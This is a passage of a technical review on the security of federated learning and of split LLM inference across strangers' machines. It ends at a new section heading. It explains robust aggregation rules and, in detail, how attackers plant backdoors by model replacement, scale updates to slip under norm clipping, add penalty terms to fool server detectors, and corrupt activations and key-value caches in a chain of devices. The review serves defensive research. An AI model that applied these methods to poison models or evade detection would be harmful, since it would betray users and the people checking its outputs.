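# Security of federated learning and of real-time distributed inference: why defences for training do not carry over

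## How federated learning and split inference work, and whom each must trust

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many people or organisations who hold it. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting model changes to a central server, which merges them. Google introduced the method in 2017. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and a risk-prediction service from the Chinese bank WeBank among the products that use it.

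Split inference is used after a model has been trained. Inference means running the model to get an answer, and in split inference two or more devices each run some of the model's layers (the successive steps of calculation that turn an input into an output). This is usually done because the model needs more memory than one device has. The open language models OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, for example, need over 350 GB of accelerator memory (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*), far more than any consumer graphics card has.

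In both federated learning and split inference, people rely on machines that they do not control, but security researchers have studied federated learning far more. Hundreds of papers cover attacks on it and defences against them, and most deal with training updates that corrupt the model or leak private data. Whether this work helps protect a user whose question is passing through strangers' computers in real time depends on what each device computes and sees, and on how long the user can wait.

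### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe as the most widely used way of combining updates. In round $t$ the server sends the current model, a long list of numerical weights $\theta_t$, to the clients it has chosen. Each client $c$ trains that model on its own data and ends up with slightly different weights. It sends back the difference, its update $u_t^{(c)}$. Kuehne-Schlinkert (2026), in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, writes the server's step as

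$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_c \alpha_c \, u_t^{(c)}$$

The factors $\alpha_c$ are non-negative. FedAvg normally sets each one to the client's share of all the training examples, so they add up to one and the new model is the weighted average of the clients' models. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 records, which gives factors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and one of the model's weights is 0.500. If the clients' updates to that weight are +0.10, −0.02 and +0.05, the server adds 0.010 − 0.006 + 0.030 to it and gets 0.534. The server does the same for every other weight, sends out the new model and starts the next round. Training usually takes hundreds of rounds, according to *Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2025).

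In federated learning, a client can send a dishonest update, and the server cannot inspect the data behind it. But the server receives many proposed changes to the same weights, and it collects them all before changing the model. Robust aggregation, a family of rules for combining updates so that a minority of bad ones has limited effect, depends on this. The server can also discard a round that went badly and keep the old model.

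### One query through a chain of devices

Borzunov and colleagues built Petals, a system that later papers on running language models across the internet routinely take as their starting point. Client software on the user's machine splits a query into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents it. The client holds little more than these look-up tables, under 3 per cent of the weights for BLOOM-176B. Other people's machines hold the rest. Each runs one stage, a consecutive group of layers, and passes its output, called the activation, to the next. The last machine returns its activation to the client, which converts it into a score for every possible next token and picks one.

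This first pass, which processes the whole prompt at once, is called prefill. In the decoding phase that follows, the client sends the embedding of the token it has just picked down the same chain, gets the next token, and repeats until the answer is complete. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *PARALLAX* that prefill involves a lot of arithmetic, whereas each decoding step involves little arithmetic but has to read a large store of earlier results from memory.

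That store is the key-value cache. Each layer of a language model relates the current token to the earlier ones using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. These do not change once computed, so each stage keeps the keys and values of its own layers until the query ends. A model the size of GPT-3 has 96 layers, with 12,288 numbers in each key and each value. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up about 4.7 MB per token, which for a text of 2,048 tokens gives the 9.6 GB that Borzunov and colleagues report. If the model were split into eight equal stages, each would hold about 1.2 GB.

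Because of the cache, very little data crosses the network during decoding. One token's activation in such a model is 12,288 numbers, or 24 KiB. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026), which presents the BloomBee system, puts the volume between two stages on the order of 100 KB. But decoding needs many more rounds of communication than training. Borzunov and colleagues count rounds in proportion to $n$ for training an $n$-layer model on a text, and in proportion to $n \cdot t$ for generating the same text of $t$ tokens. Training can keep all the stages busy at once with small batches. In decoding, as *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) points out, each token depends on the one before it, so the steps must run in sequence. With eight stages, an answer of 200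 tokens takes 1,600 stage computations in a row.

Volunteers' machines also disappear without warning, and when one does, its part of the key-value cache is lost with it. Petals therefore keeps a second cache on the client, holding every input the client's query has sent to each stage. When a call to one server fails, the client bans that server, finds another with the same layers and replays the stored inputs to rebuild the lost state. This handles crashes well, but a server that returns wrong numbers on time causes no failed call, so the client carries on. Petals allows the client and the next stage to compare checksums, short fingerprints of the activation each has received, which would expose a server that sent them different versions but not one that sent both the same wrong version.

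### The systems in use, and the trust behind them

Petals itself is close to dormant. In October 2026, ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of open-source projects, showed that nobody had changed the code since 7 September 2024 and that the latest release was about three years old. It listed 292 downloads of the main package in the previous month. The project's site, Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style*, still advertises up to 6 tokens a second for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights and up to 4 for Falcon with 180 billion.

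Parallax, the system of Tong and colleagues, is newer. The company Gradient (2025) launched it in November 2025, with verification features still planned, and the code is public on GitHub under the account GradientHQ. Parallax assembles a new chain of machines for each request. The participating machines publish how long they take per layer and how long messages take between them, and the scheduler looks for the fastest path that covers every layer once and in order. It also favours chains with few stages, because sending a message between two distant machines can take much longer than the computation at either end.

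*Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes more recent software that puts layers 0 to 15 of a model on one machine, 16 to 31 on the next, and so on, over a private network or a public one that anybody can join. McKelvey writes for Iroh, which makes the networking library the software uses, so this is a supplier's account. Iroh's *Buzz* says that Block is using Mesh LLM to pool a community's spare computers for AI agents. SwarmLLM, also newer, connects every new installation to a public swarm by default. Its developers still label it alpha software and report running a 14-billion-weight model across three machines on two continents.

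Split inference covers arrangements with quite different degrees of trust. The simplest has two parties. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model between a local device that the user trusts and a single cloud server that the user does not. The user at least knows who runs the server and has no other party to worry about. A company can also spread a model over its own computers. *Cascadia* (2026) is a design of this kind for office machines, with controlled admission, receipts for work done and a way to revoke a machine's membership. Users have the least reason to trust Petals and the public swarms, where several strangers run the stages and the chain of machines may change from one question to the next.

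*Trust-Aware Routing for Distributed Generative AI Inference at the Edge* (2026) classifies Petals as assuming that participating machines cooperate, and Parallax as allowing only for variation in their performance. On that reading, neither accounts for a machine whose operator deliberately sends false data. SwarmLLM's documentation, however, lists reputation scores, signed reports and an optional mode in which the user's own machine runs the first and last groups of layers. This mode adds roughly one round trip per token.

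*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market that is easy to confuse with these arrangements. Each stranger's machine runs a complete model and answers a job alone, so there is no chain of workers. The worker can read the prompt, but a second worker could answer the same query for comparison. When several complete models answer one query and a rule combines their answers, the arrangement is federated inference.

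### The kinds of attacker

Security papers classify attackers by how they behave. An honest-but-curious participant follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. A Byzantine participant may send anything, and the defender does not try to determine whether the cause is malice or a fault. Participants of either kind may collude. Li and colleagues note that papers on federated learning often assume that some percentage of clients are malicious and agree on a common strategy. An attacker may also be an outsider on the network, and Zhang and colleagues assume one who can drop or replace messages and force participants out of a round.

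Papers on federated learning differ on how far the server can be trusted. Kuehne-Schlinkert trusts it completely, because the participants are some five to fifty named organisations under contract. Zhang and colleagues consider a server that adds up the updates correctly but tries to reconstruct the training data from them. The difference matters to a defender because a defence run by the server gives no protection if the server is the attacker.

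In split inference, an honest-but-curious stage sees the activation of every token that passes through it, and activations can leak the text they encode. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, regard this as a new kind of exposure that does not exist when a whole model runs in one place. A Byzantine stage can change the answer, and the effect can last even if the stage computes correctly from then on. Later stages compute keys and values from its false activation and store them in their caches, and the model uses those entries for every later token.

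Motives vary more than the formal categories suggest. A paid worker can save electricity by secretly running a smaller model than the customer asked for, and Lin and Zhang design their whole scheme around this motive. Unpaid volunteers seem to have motives to cheat too, such as curiosity or sabotage. Lin and Zhang claim they have none because volunteer computing pays nothing, but the same paper mentions that volunteer projects have long used random spot checks against saboteurs.

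Participants can also lie before any work begins. Li and colleagues describe clients that exaggerate their computing resources to be selected for federated training. In Petals, a server could similarly overstate its speed to attract more queries than it would if it reported honestly. The client measures network delay itself but relies on each server's own figure for computing speed, then picks the chain of servers with the lowest total time.

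### Why research on federated learning concentrates on training

Federated learning produces a shared model that all participants depend on, and an attacker who corrupts it during training harms everyone who uses it later. After training, each client normally runs its own full copy of the model, so no other participant handles its queries. Kuehne-Schlinkert rules out attacks at inference time because "trained models are operated locally inside each silo", where a silo is one of the participating organisations. Sometimes the provider offers the model as an online service instead. The user then trusts that provider with the query, but the other clients are still not involved.

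The same emphasis is visible in what the literature collects and defends. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues screened 2,002 papers and kept 217; the search terms they give as examples for attacks include data poisoning and backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only on inputs the attacker chose. Zhang and colleagues are more thorough than most in that they define a separate threat model for the period after deployment. Yet even there the attacker wins by learning something about the training data, for instance whether a certain patient's record was in it. Today's queries are not what the defence protects. (The vocabulary can mislead here. An "inference attack" in these papers is one that deduces facts about training data, and has nothing to do with running the model to answer a query.)

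One exception is the adversarial input, a picture or text altered slightly so that the finished model gets it wrong. Li and colleagues include this attack in their life cycle of federated learning, at the point where users gain access to the model. Any published model is vulnerable to such inputs, however it was trained, but a former client has an advantage because it holds the weights and can test its inputs on its own machines. The attacker is the person who submits the query, and the computation itself runs correctly.

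Vertical federated learning is much closer to split inference than the ordinary, horizontal form is. In the horizontal form, clients hold the same kind of information about different people, as when several hospitals keep similar records on different patients. In the vertical form, they hold different information about the same people. Li and colleagues give the example of a bank and a telecom operator in one city. Suppose the two train a model to predict whether a borrower will repay. The bank's part processes income and past loans, the operator's part processes phone bills, and a final part combines the two intermediate results into a score. Neither firm has all the inputs, so both must take part live each time a new applicant is scored, and each can distort the result or study what the other sends. This differs from splitting a language model into stages that run one after another, because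 the two parts run in parallel and the two firms know each other's identities. Even so, protecting only the training rounds would leave the live scoring unprotected.

With that branch set aside, the two settings compare as follows.

| | Federated learning (horizontal) | Split inference |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The shared model and the clients' training data | The answer to one query and the text of that query |
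| Attacker's position | One client among many that work in parallel, or the server | One stage in a chain, with every later stage depending on its output |
| What crosses the network | One update per client per round, with a number for every model weight | One activation per stage per token |
| When harm appears | After the server merges the updates, often only when people use the finished model | In the token under way and those that follow; a leak is immediate |
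| How long a defence may take | Seconds or more per round, and the server can undo a round | Milliseconds per stage, and the user may already have read the text |

Federated learning sends much more data per message than split inference. Kuehne-Schlinkert's test network is tiny by the standards of language models, with 26.3 million weights, but one update for it would fill about 105 MB at four bytes per weight. The activation of a single token in a model the size of GPT-3 fills 24 KiB. A defender of split inference therefore has far less data to examine at each step, but must examine it far more often.

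### An illustrative latency budget

If a chain has eight stages and each takes 40 ms per token, including computation and the network hop, one token takes 8 × 40 = 320 ms. These are hypothetical round numbers. An answer of 200 tokens then takes about 64 seconds, counting prefill as one more pass of the same length. The speed is about three tokens a second, a little below what Petals advertises for Falcon and well above the roughly one step a second that *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* quotes for Petals with BLOOM-176B.

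If every stage also runs a 20 ms security check and waits for the result before passing anything on, a token takes 8 × 60 = 480 ms and the answer takes 96 seconds, 32 seconds longer than without the check. Such delays matter far less in training. The audit that Kuehne-Schlinkert proposes for federated learning takes the server 32 ms a round, while a round of training a deep network lasts seconds. In split inference, a 32 ms check at each of the eight stages would add 51 seconds to the answer.

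Using fewer stages reduces the delay. If 30 of the 40 ms per stage go to the network hop and 10 to computation, four stages with twice as many layers each would take 50 ms apiece, or 200 ms a token. A 20 ms check at each stage would bring the total to 280 ms, which is still faster than the original eight stages without any check. However, each stranger would then run a quarter of the model instead of an eighth. Checks can also run in the background while decoding continues, as Petals does with its checksums. This adds almost no delay for the user, but a failed check then arrives after the bad activation has moved on, and the client has to withdraw text that may already have been displayed or passed to another program.

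The time budget matters only when someone is waiting for the result. BloomBee is designed for offline work, such as processing a batch of documents overnight, on the grounds that internet delays are too long for anything else. Such a job has time for a check lasting several seconds, or for a second run on other machines.

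## Poisoned updates and robust aggregation in federated learning

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training. In federated learning, a malicious client can poison the shared model through its updates, and the server cannot check them by repeating the training because it does not have the client's data. Since 2017 the main defence has been robust aggregation, which replaces FedAvg's weighted average.

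### What a malicious client controls

An attacker who takes over a client controls its training data, how it trains and the update it sends, and can change all of these from round to round. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) describe these powers and specify that the attacker controls neither the server's rule for combining updates nor the training of honest clients. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the finished model to be wrong as often as possible, for example to sabotage a competitor's system (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*). In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to fail only on chosen inputs and work normally otherwise, so that nobody notices.

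Label flipping is the simplest method. The client changes only the labels on its pictures or texts, then trains as usual. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, lists three ways to pick the false label: at random, by reversing the order of the classes, or by assigning one fixed wrong label. With handwritten digits, reversing the order labels every 0 as a 9 and every 1 as an 8. Label flipping takes little skill, but averaging with many honest updates dilutes its effect.

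In model poisoning, the client manipulates the update directly. It can send random numbers, or reverse the signs of its honest update, which moves the model away from the right answer. It can also calculate which numbers will do the most damage.

### Why the average fails, and the first robust rules

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average withstands even one Byzantine client. Suppose client $a$ knows the other updates and wants the server's total change to be $U$. It sends

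$$u^{(a)} = \frac{1}{\alpha_a}\Big(U - \sum_{c \neq a} \alpha_c\, u^{(c)}\Big)$$

In the earlier example of three clients with factors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, one of the model's weights was 0.500, and the second and third clients together added 0.024 to it. The first client, which holds a tenth of the data, can set the weight to exactly 0.800 by sending an update of (0.300 − 0.024) / 0.1 = 2.76.

The server could instead pick the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this rule tolerates one bad client but not two. If there are two, the first can send an enormous update that pulls the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. The second then sends an update at that average, and the server picks it.

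Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant updates. Let $n$ be the number of clients in the round and $f$ the largest number of bad ones the server wants to withstand. For each update $u_i$ the server finds the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates, the set $N_i$, and computes a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

The server then applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, so a round with 20 clients can contain up to eight bad ones. It also requires the honest updates to lie close to the true gradient, which is the direction and size of the change computed from the complete data. With 20 clients and four bad ones, the proof allows honest updates to differ from the gradient by only about a tenth of its length. Clients can reduce their error by computing each update from more examples, but the gradient usually shrinks as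 training nears its end, so the condition becomes harder to meet.

Two other early rules treat each weight of the model separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle one of the values that clients propose for a weight. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) derived error rates for both. If a share $\beta$ of $n$ clients is bad and each client has $k$ records, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order

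$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

The first term is the error the attack adds. If the share of bad clients stays the same, only more data per client reduces this error, not more clients. Fang and colleagues note that this rate holds for strongly convex problems, whose error surface is a single bowl, but deep networks do not have such a surface.

Later rules combine these ideas. Multi-Krum selects several updates by Krum's principle and averages them, which uses more of the honest clients' work. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) describes Bulyan, which first selects $n - 2f$ updates with a rule such as Krum and then trims the values for each weight. Trimming guards against an attacker who changes one weight drastically, which hardly affects the distances Krum computes over millions of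 weights. Bulyan's guarantee holds only if fewer than about a quarter of the clients are bad.

### Backdoors, model replacement and norm clipping

The first robust aggregation rules were meant to stop bad updates from disrupting training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied a different danger, a model that performs its task well but also contains a backdoor. They trained an image classifier to label green cars, or cars with racing stripes, as birds, and a word predictor to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen brand name. Because these backdoors work on unaltered photographs and sentences, an ordinary user can trigger one by accident. Other backdoors respond only to a pattern of pixels that someone has to add to the image.

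Their method is model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$, takes the difference between $X$ and the current model $\theta_t$, and multiplies it to undo the dilution by averaging:

$$u^{(a)} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha_a}\,(X - \theta_t)$$

This is the formula of Blanchard and colleagues without the other clients' updates. The attacker does not need to know them, because late in training they nearly cancel out. In the three-client example, the attacker would send 3.0 instead of 2.76, and the weight would end at 0.824 instead of 0.800.

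In the image experiment, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round, and the attacker scaled its update by a factor of 100. One malicious client in a single round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100 per cent without reducing accuracy on the main task. Poisoning the training data alone failed to plant the backdoor in the same setting. The word predictor learned from the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, 100 per round. Controlling 0.01 per cent of them, about eight users, was enough for a mean backdoor accuracy of 50 per cent. Honest training gradually erases a backdoor, but even one that the researchers considered fairly poor lasted more than 20 rounds.

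*Curse or Redemption?* (2021) found a weaker effect. Scaling malicious models by factors of 5 and 10 made the backdoor only slightly more successful and lowered the model's accuracy. These factors are much smaller than 100, but the factor an attacker needs depends on the number of clients and the server's settings, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

Scaled updates are long, and norm clipping exploits this. The server fixes a maximum length $\tau$, shrinks every longer update to that length and then averages:

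$$u \;\leftarrow\; u \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) recommends clipping against attackers who scale their updates without restraint, but also describes how an attacker can adapt. An attacker that intends to multiply its update by 10 trains the backdoored model while keeping the change below $\tau/10$, so the scaled update stays within the clipping threshold $\tau$. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) combines this restricted training with model replacement. It also builds backdoors from rare inputs, such as handwritten digits from historical sources. Honest clients are unlikely to have such inputs, so their updates are unlikely to correct the backdoor.

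Attackers can avoid other detectors in a similar way. Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training objective for anything the server's detector would flag as unusual, and the resulting models passed even fairly sophisticated tests. A later attack, Neurotoxin, changes only weights that honest clients rarely update, so the backdoor lasts longer.

### An example with five clients

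Suppose four honest clients propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 to one weight, an average of 1.0. A fifth client is malicious, and the server is set up to tolerate one malicious client. The table shows the result of each rule when the attacker sends 100 and when it sends 0.9, with a clipping limit of 1.2.

| Rule | Attacker sends 100 | Attacker sends 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | 0.98 |
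| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 or 1.0 |
| Norm clipping, then mean | 1.04 | 0.98 |

Every robust rule works against the crude attack, in which the attacker sends 100. The trimmed mean is slightly high because it drops the honest 0.9 along with the 100. If the attacker sends 0.9 instead, it is indistinguishable from the honest client that sent the same value. The trimmed mean then drops one 0.9 and the honest 1.1, leaving 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Its result of 0.97 is further from 1.0 than the plain mean's 0.98. Krum gives 0.9 and 1.0 equal scores here, and Blanchard and colleagues break ties in favour of the lowest-numbered client. If that client sent 0.9, Krum's result is even further from 1.0.

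A bias of 0.03 in one round is harmless, but if it recurred in each of 100 rounds, the weight would move by about 96.7 instead of 100. In real training, honest clients start each round from the current model and would correct part of the error, but the attacker can also attack again each round and apply the same small bias to millions of weights.

### Attackers who adapt to the rule

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that an attacker can succeed with updates that stay within the normal range, although Blanchard and colleagues had expected malicious updates to lie far from honest ones. The attacker uses the updates of the clients it controls to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values for each weight. Every malicious client then sends $\mu + z\sigma$, with $z$ as large as possible without making the value stand out.

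If 24 of 50 clients are malicious and two of the 26 honest clients propose something larger than the malicious value, the malicious value is the median, because 24 honest values lie below it and two above. Baruch and colleagues computed $z = 1.75$ for this case by taking the fraction over all 50 clients. Zhang, Liu and colleagues restate the formula with only the 26 honest clients in the denominator, which gives about 1.4 and fits the reasoning better. In practice, the attack needs far fewer malicious clients. Baruch and colleagues report that 20 per cent were enough to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by 50 per cent. The same share could also plant backdoors without hurting accuracy. They report that the same malicious values worked against Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, so the attacker did not need to know which defence the server used.

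Fang and colleagues instead tailored their attack to the aggregation rule. In each round, the attacker estimates which way every weight would move without an attack, then searches for updates that push the result as far as possible in the opposite direction. Against Krum, the attacker looks for the update that pushes furthest while still being selected. This attack raised the error rate of a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 0.11 to 0.75 under Krum. The mathematical guarantees for these rules still held, because they describe how the error shrinks as data grows and ignore constant factors, so an error 100 times larger can satisfy the same guarantee.

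The mimic attack, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues include in their benchmark, exploits the same freedom. Malicious clients copy one honest client's update, so every submission is plausible, but the model learns too much from that client and too little from the rest.

Some defences therefore give the server its own data. Fang and colleagues tested a defence in which the server checks the submitted models on a validation set and removes the most harmful ones. Removing models that raised the loss, a graded measure of error, worked better than removing those that raised the number of mistakes. Removing models by loss stopped attacks designed for the trimmed mean in some cases, but was not effective against those designed for Krum.

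*FLTrust* (2020) has the server collect a small, clean training set, the root dataset. In each round the server trains on this set and obtains an update $u_0$ of its own. It gives every client a trust score, $w_i = \max(0, \cos(u_i, u_0))$, where the cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way and negative if they point in opposing directions. It then rescales all updates to the length of $u_0$ and averages them by trust:

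$$u = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i} \sum_i w_i \,\frac{\lVert u_0 \rVert}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\, u_i$$

An update that points away from the server's gets no weight, and scaling up an update gives an attacker no advantage. *FLTrust* reports that, in tests on six datasets, models trained with a large fraction of malicious clients that adapted to the defence were as good as those from FedAvg without an attack. The designers ran these tests themselves, and the method depends on the root dataset resembling what clients hold. Companies often turn to federated learning because they cannot collect such data.

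### What robust averaging guarantees

Researchers now compare rules by a common definition. A rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and every subset $S$ of $n - f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{n - f} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the subset. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and that average. The right side is the variance within the subset multiplied by a constant $\kappa$. Because the inequality must hold for every subset of that size, it holds for the honest clients, whoever they are. If they all send the same vector, the rule has to return exactly that vector.

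In the example with five clients, the honest values have a variance of 0.005. When the attacker sends 0.9, the squared error of the trimmed mean is about 0.0011, or 0.22 times the variance. Krum's squared error is 0.01 if it picks 0.9, which is twice the variance. No finite $\kappa$ exists for the plain mean, because the attacker can make its error arbitrarily large.

The constant $\kappa$ grows quickly as the number of bad clients approaches half the total. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025) proved that averaging the $n - f$ updates that lie closest together satisfies the definition with $\kappa = 4\,(1 + f/(n - 2f))$. With 20 clients, $\kappa$ is 5.3 if four are bad, 12 if eight are and 22 if nine are. Finding the closest updates exactly with eight bad clients would require searching 125,970 subsets, so in practice the team estimates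 the probability that each client is honest. This approximation is faster, but the proof does not cover it.

Multi-Krum dates from 2017, and many people prefer it to Krum because it performs better in experiments. But in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) say they give the first proof that it is robust. Their bounds on its error are never worse than those for Krum and are better in realistic conditions.

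The definition limits how far the result lies from the honest average, but does not ensure that the model moves in the right direction. Subtracting 0.98 from every number in the second column's example gives honest proposals of −0.08, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.02 and an attacker's proposal of −0.08. The honest average is then 0.02, but the trimmed mean is −0.013, so the weight moves the wrong way. In the inner product manipulation attack, which is also in the benchmark of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the attacker exploits this weakness by sending a negative multiple of the honest updates. A small distance does not rule out a backdoor either, as the experiments of Baruch and colleagues showed.

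### When honest clients differ

The right side of the inequality grows with the differences among honest clients. In federated learning these can be large, because one person's photographs or messages are unlike another's. The server then has to tolerate larger deviations, including those from attackers. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025) describes this loss of protection as a significant shortcoming of current robust rules.

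Robust rules can also lower accuracy when nobody attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached an accuracy of 86.6 per cent, Multi-Krum 86.2, the median 84.2, Bulyan 81.1 and Krum only 46.9. Krum bases each step on a single client's update, and one client may have hardly any pictures of some classes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that Krum made their backdoor attack more effective.

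Large models add to the difficulty. The favourable error rates for the median and the trimmed mean assume that honest updates follow a well-behaved distribution. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under a weaker assumption, which limits only the updates' covariance, the error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of weights. For the network of 26.3 million weights in Kuehne-Schlinkert's tests, the worst-case error is about 5,100 times the best possible rate, though the error with real updates may be smaller.

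*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proposes a remedy that works with any of these rules. Before aggregating, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, including itself. When the attacker in the five-client example sends 100, all four honest values become 1.0, and the trimmed mean returns 1.0 instead of 1.03. Li, Xiao and Skoglund make the honest updates more alike before they reach the server, by giving several devices overlapping portions of the training data. That suits a company that distributes its own data, but not hospitals that are not allowed to share theirs.

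Recent experiments do not settle how well such methods withstand attack. Karakulev and colleagues used 20 clients, of which the malicious share was 20 per cent, 40 per cent, or varied between rounds up to 45 per cent. Training took 100 rounds on two simple image sets and 200 on CIFAR-10. They report that their method consistently performed as well as the best existing ones. However, their four attacks were random updates, reversed signs, flipped labels and a pixel backdoor, none of which adapts to the server's rule. The contrast between similar and dissimilar client data was also mild. They divided the images among clients by a random procedure in which a lower setting makes the clients' data less similar, and used 1.0 for similar data and 0.5 for dissimilar data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had used 0.9 to simulate dissimilar data.

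Zhang, Liu and colleagues built their benchmark because researchers usually test a defence alone and against few attacks. They conclude that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median cope with random updates and updates with reversed signs, while attacks that imitate the statistics of honest updates are hard to detect. More than a year later, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, still find that papers use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attacks and measures, so nobody can yet rank the defences reliably.

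### How much danger production systems face

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the whole literature exaggerates the threat. Papers commonly let the attacker control up to 25 per cent of clients, and some defences aim to withstand 50 per cent. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25 per cent would mean 250 million phones. They considered far smaller shares realistic and measured how much accuracy plain averaging lost:

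| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With a robust aggregation rule, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious. Norm clipping protected as well as rules that need far more computation, and limiting how much data each client may contribute was enough against data poisoning. For federations of banks or hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective. They consider model poisoning unlikely there, because the members are under contract and professionals maintain their software.

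The case for simple defences is strong, but the case for using no defence is weaker than the paper suggests. It calls plain averaging "highly robust", but model poisoning by one client in 10,000 lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by ten percentage points. For Gboard, that share would still be about 100,000 phones, a large number to compromise but not obviously out of reach for malware. The study also covers only untargeted attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted their word-prediction backdoor with the same share of clients, 0.01 per cent, and a backdoor does not show up as lost accuracy. Two of the study's four authors worked at Google Research, which does not make the measurements wrong but is relevant because the conclusion concerns products like Google's.

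Later researchers have noted the argument but have not changed their experiments much. Karakulev and colleagues cite the study when they acknowledge that large numbers of malicious clients may be unrealistic, but still test with up to 45 per cent of clients malicious. Zhang, Liu and colleagues say in their comparison of earlier work that the study evaluated data poisoning but not model poisoning, although it evaluated both. Raj and colleagues complain that inconsistent tests make it hard to judge a method's relevance to real life, which supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' view of the state of the research but not their view of the size of the danger.

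Nearly all of this work assumes the server is trustworthy. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey that has not yet passed peer review, warns that a compromised server could change how much each client counts in the average, send different models to different clients or help a client plant a backdoor. A robust aggregation rule offers no protection against these attacks, because the compromised server runs it.

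### What the guarantees assume

Even with an honest server, the defences work only under certain conditions. Some apply to every robust rule and others only to particular ones.

1. The submissions are comparable. All clients start a round from the same model and propose changes to the same weights, so the server can compare their updates number by number. Honest updates also have to lie fairly close together, since the permitted error grows with their spread. The server must be able to see the individual updates, which secure aggregation, a privacy protocol that reveals only their sum, prevents.

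2. Most clients are honest. The median and the trimmed mean need more than half, Krum needs slightly more than that, and Bulyan needs about three quarters. *FLTrust* relies on the server's own clean data instead.

3. Training lasts for many rounds. Every rule leaves some error in each round, and the proofs show that the model improves over a long series of steps. They do not show that any single step is correct. If an update fails to arrive, Blanchard and colleagues' server counts it as zero and carries on.

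4. The server has time to validate a result before anyone uses it. It can wait for a whole round of updates, compare them all, test the new model on held-out data and go back to an earlier version. In the training procedure that Baruch and colleagues attack, the server tests the model after every round and finally keeps the most accurate version. This condition is weaker where clients already use the model while its training continues, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out.

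5. For some defences, the server has a record of each participant. Li, Xiao and Skoglund note that if the same devices misbehaved in every round, the server could identify them by collecting evidence over time. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and norm clipping judge each round separately and need no such record.

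## Why robust aggregation does not protect a chain of devices

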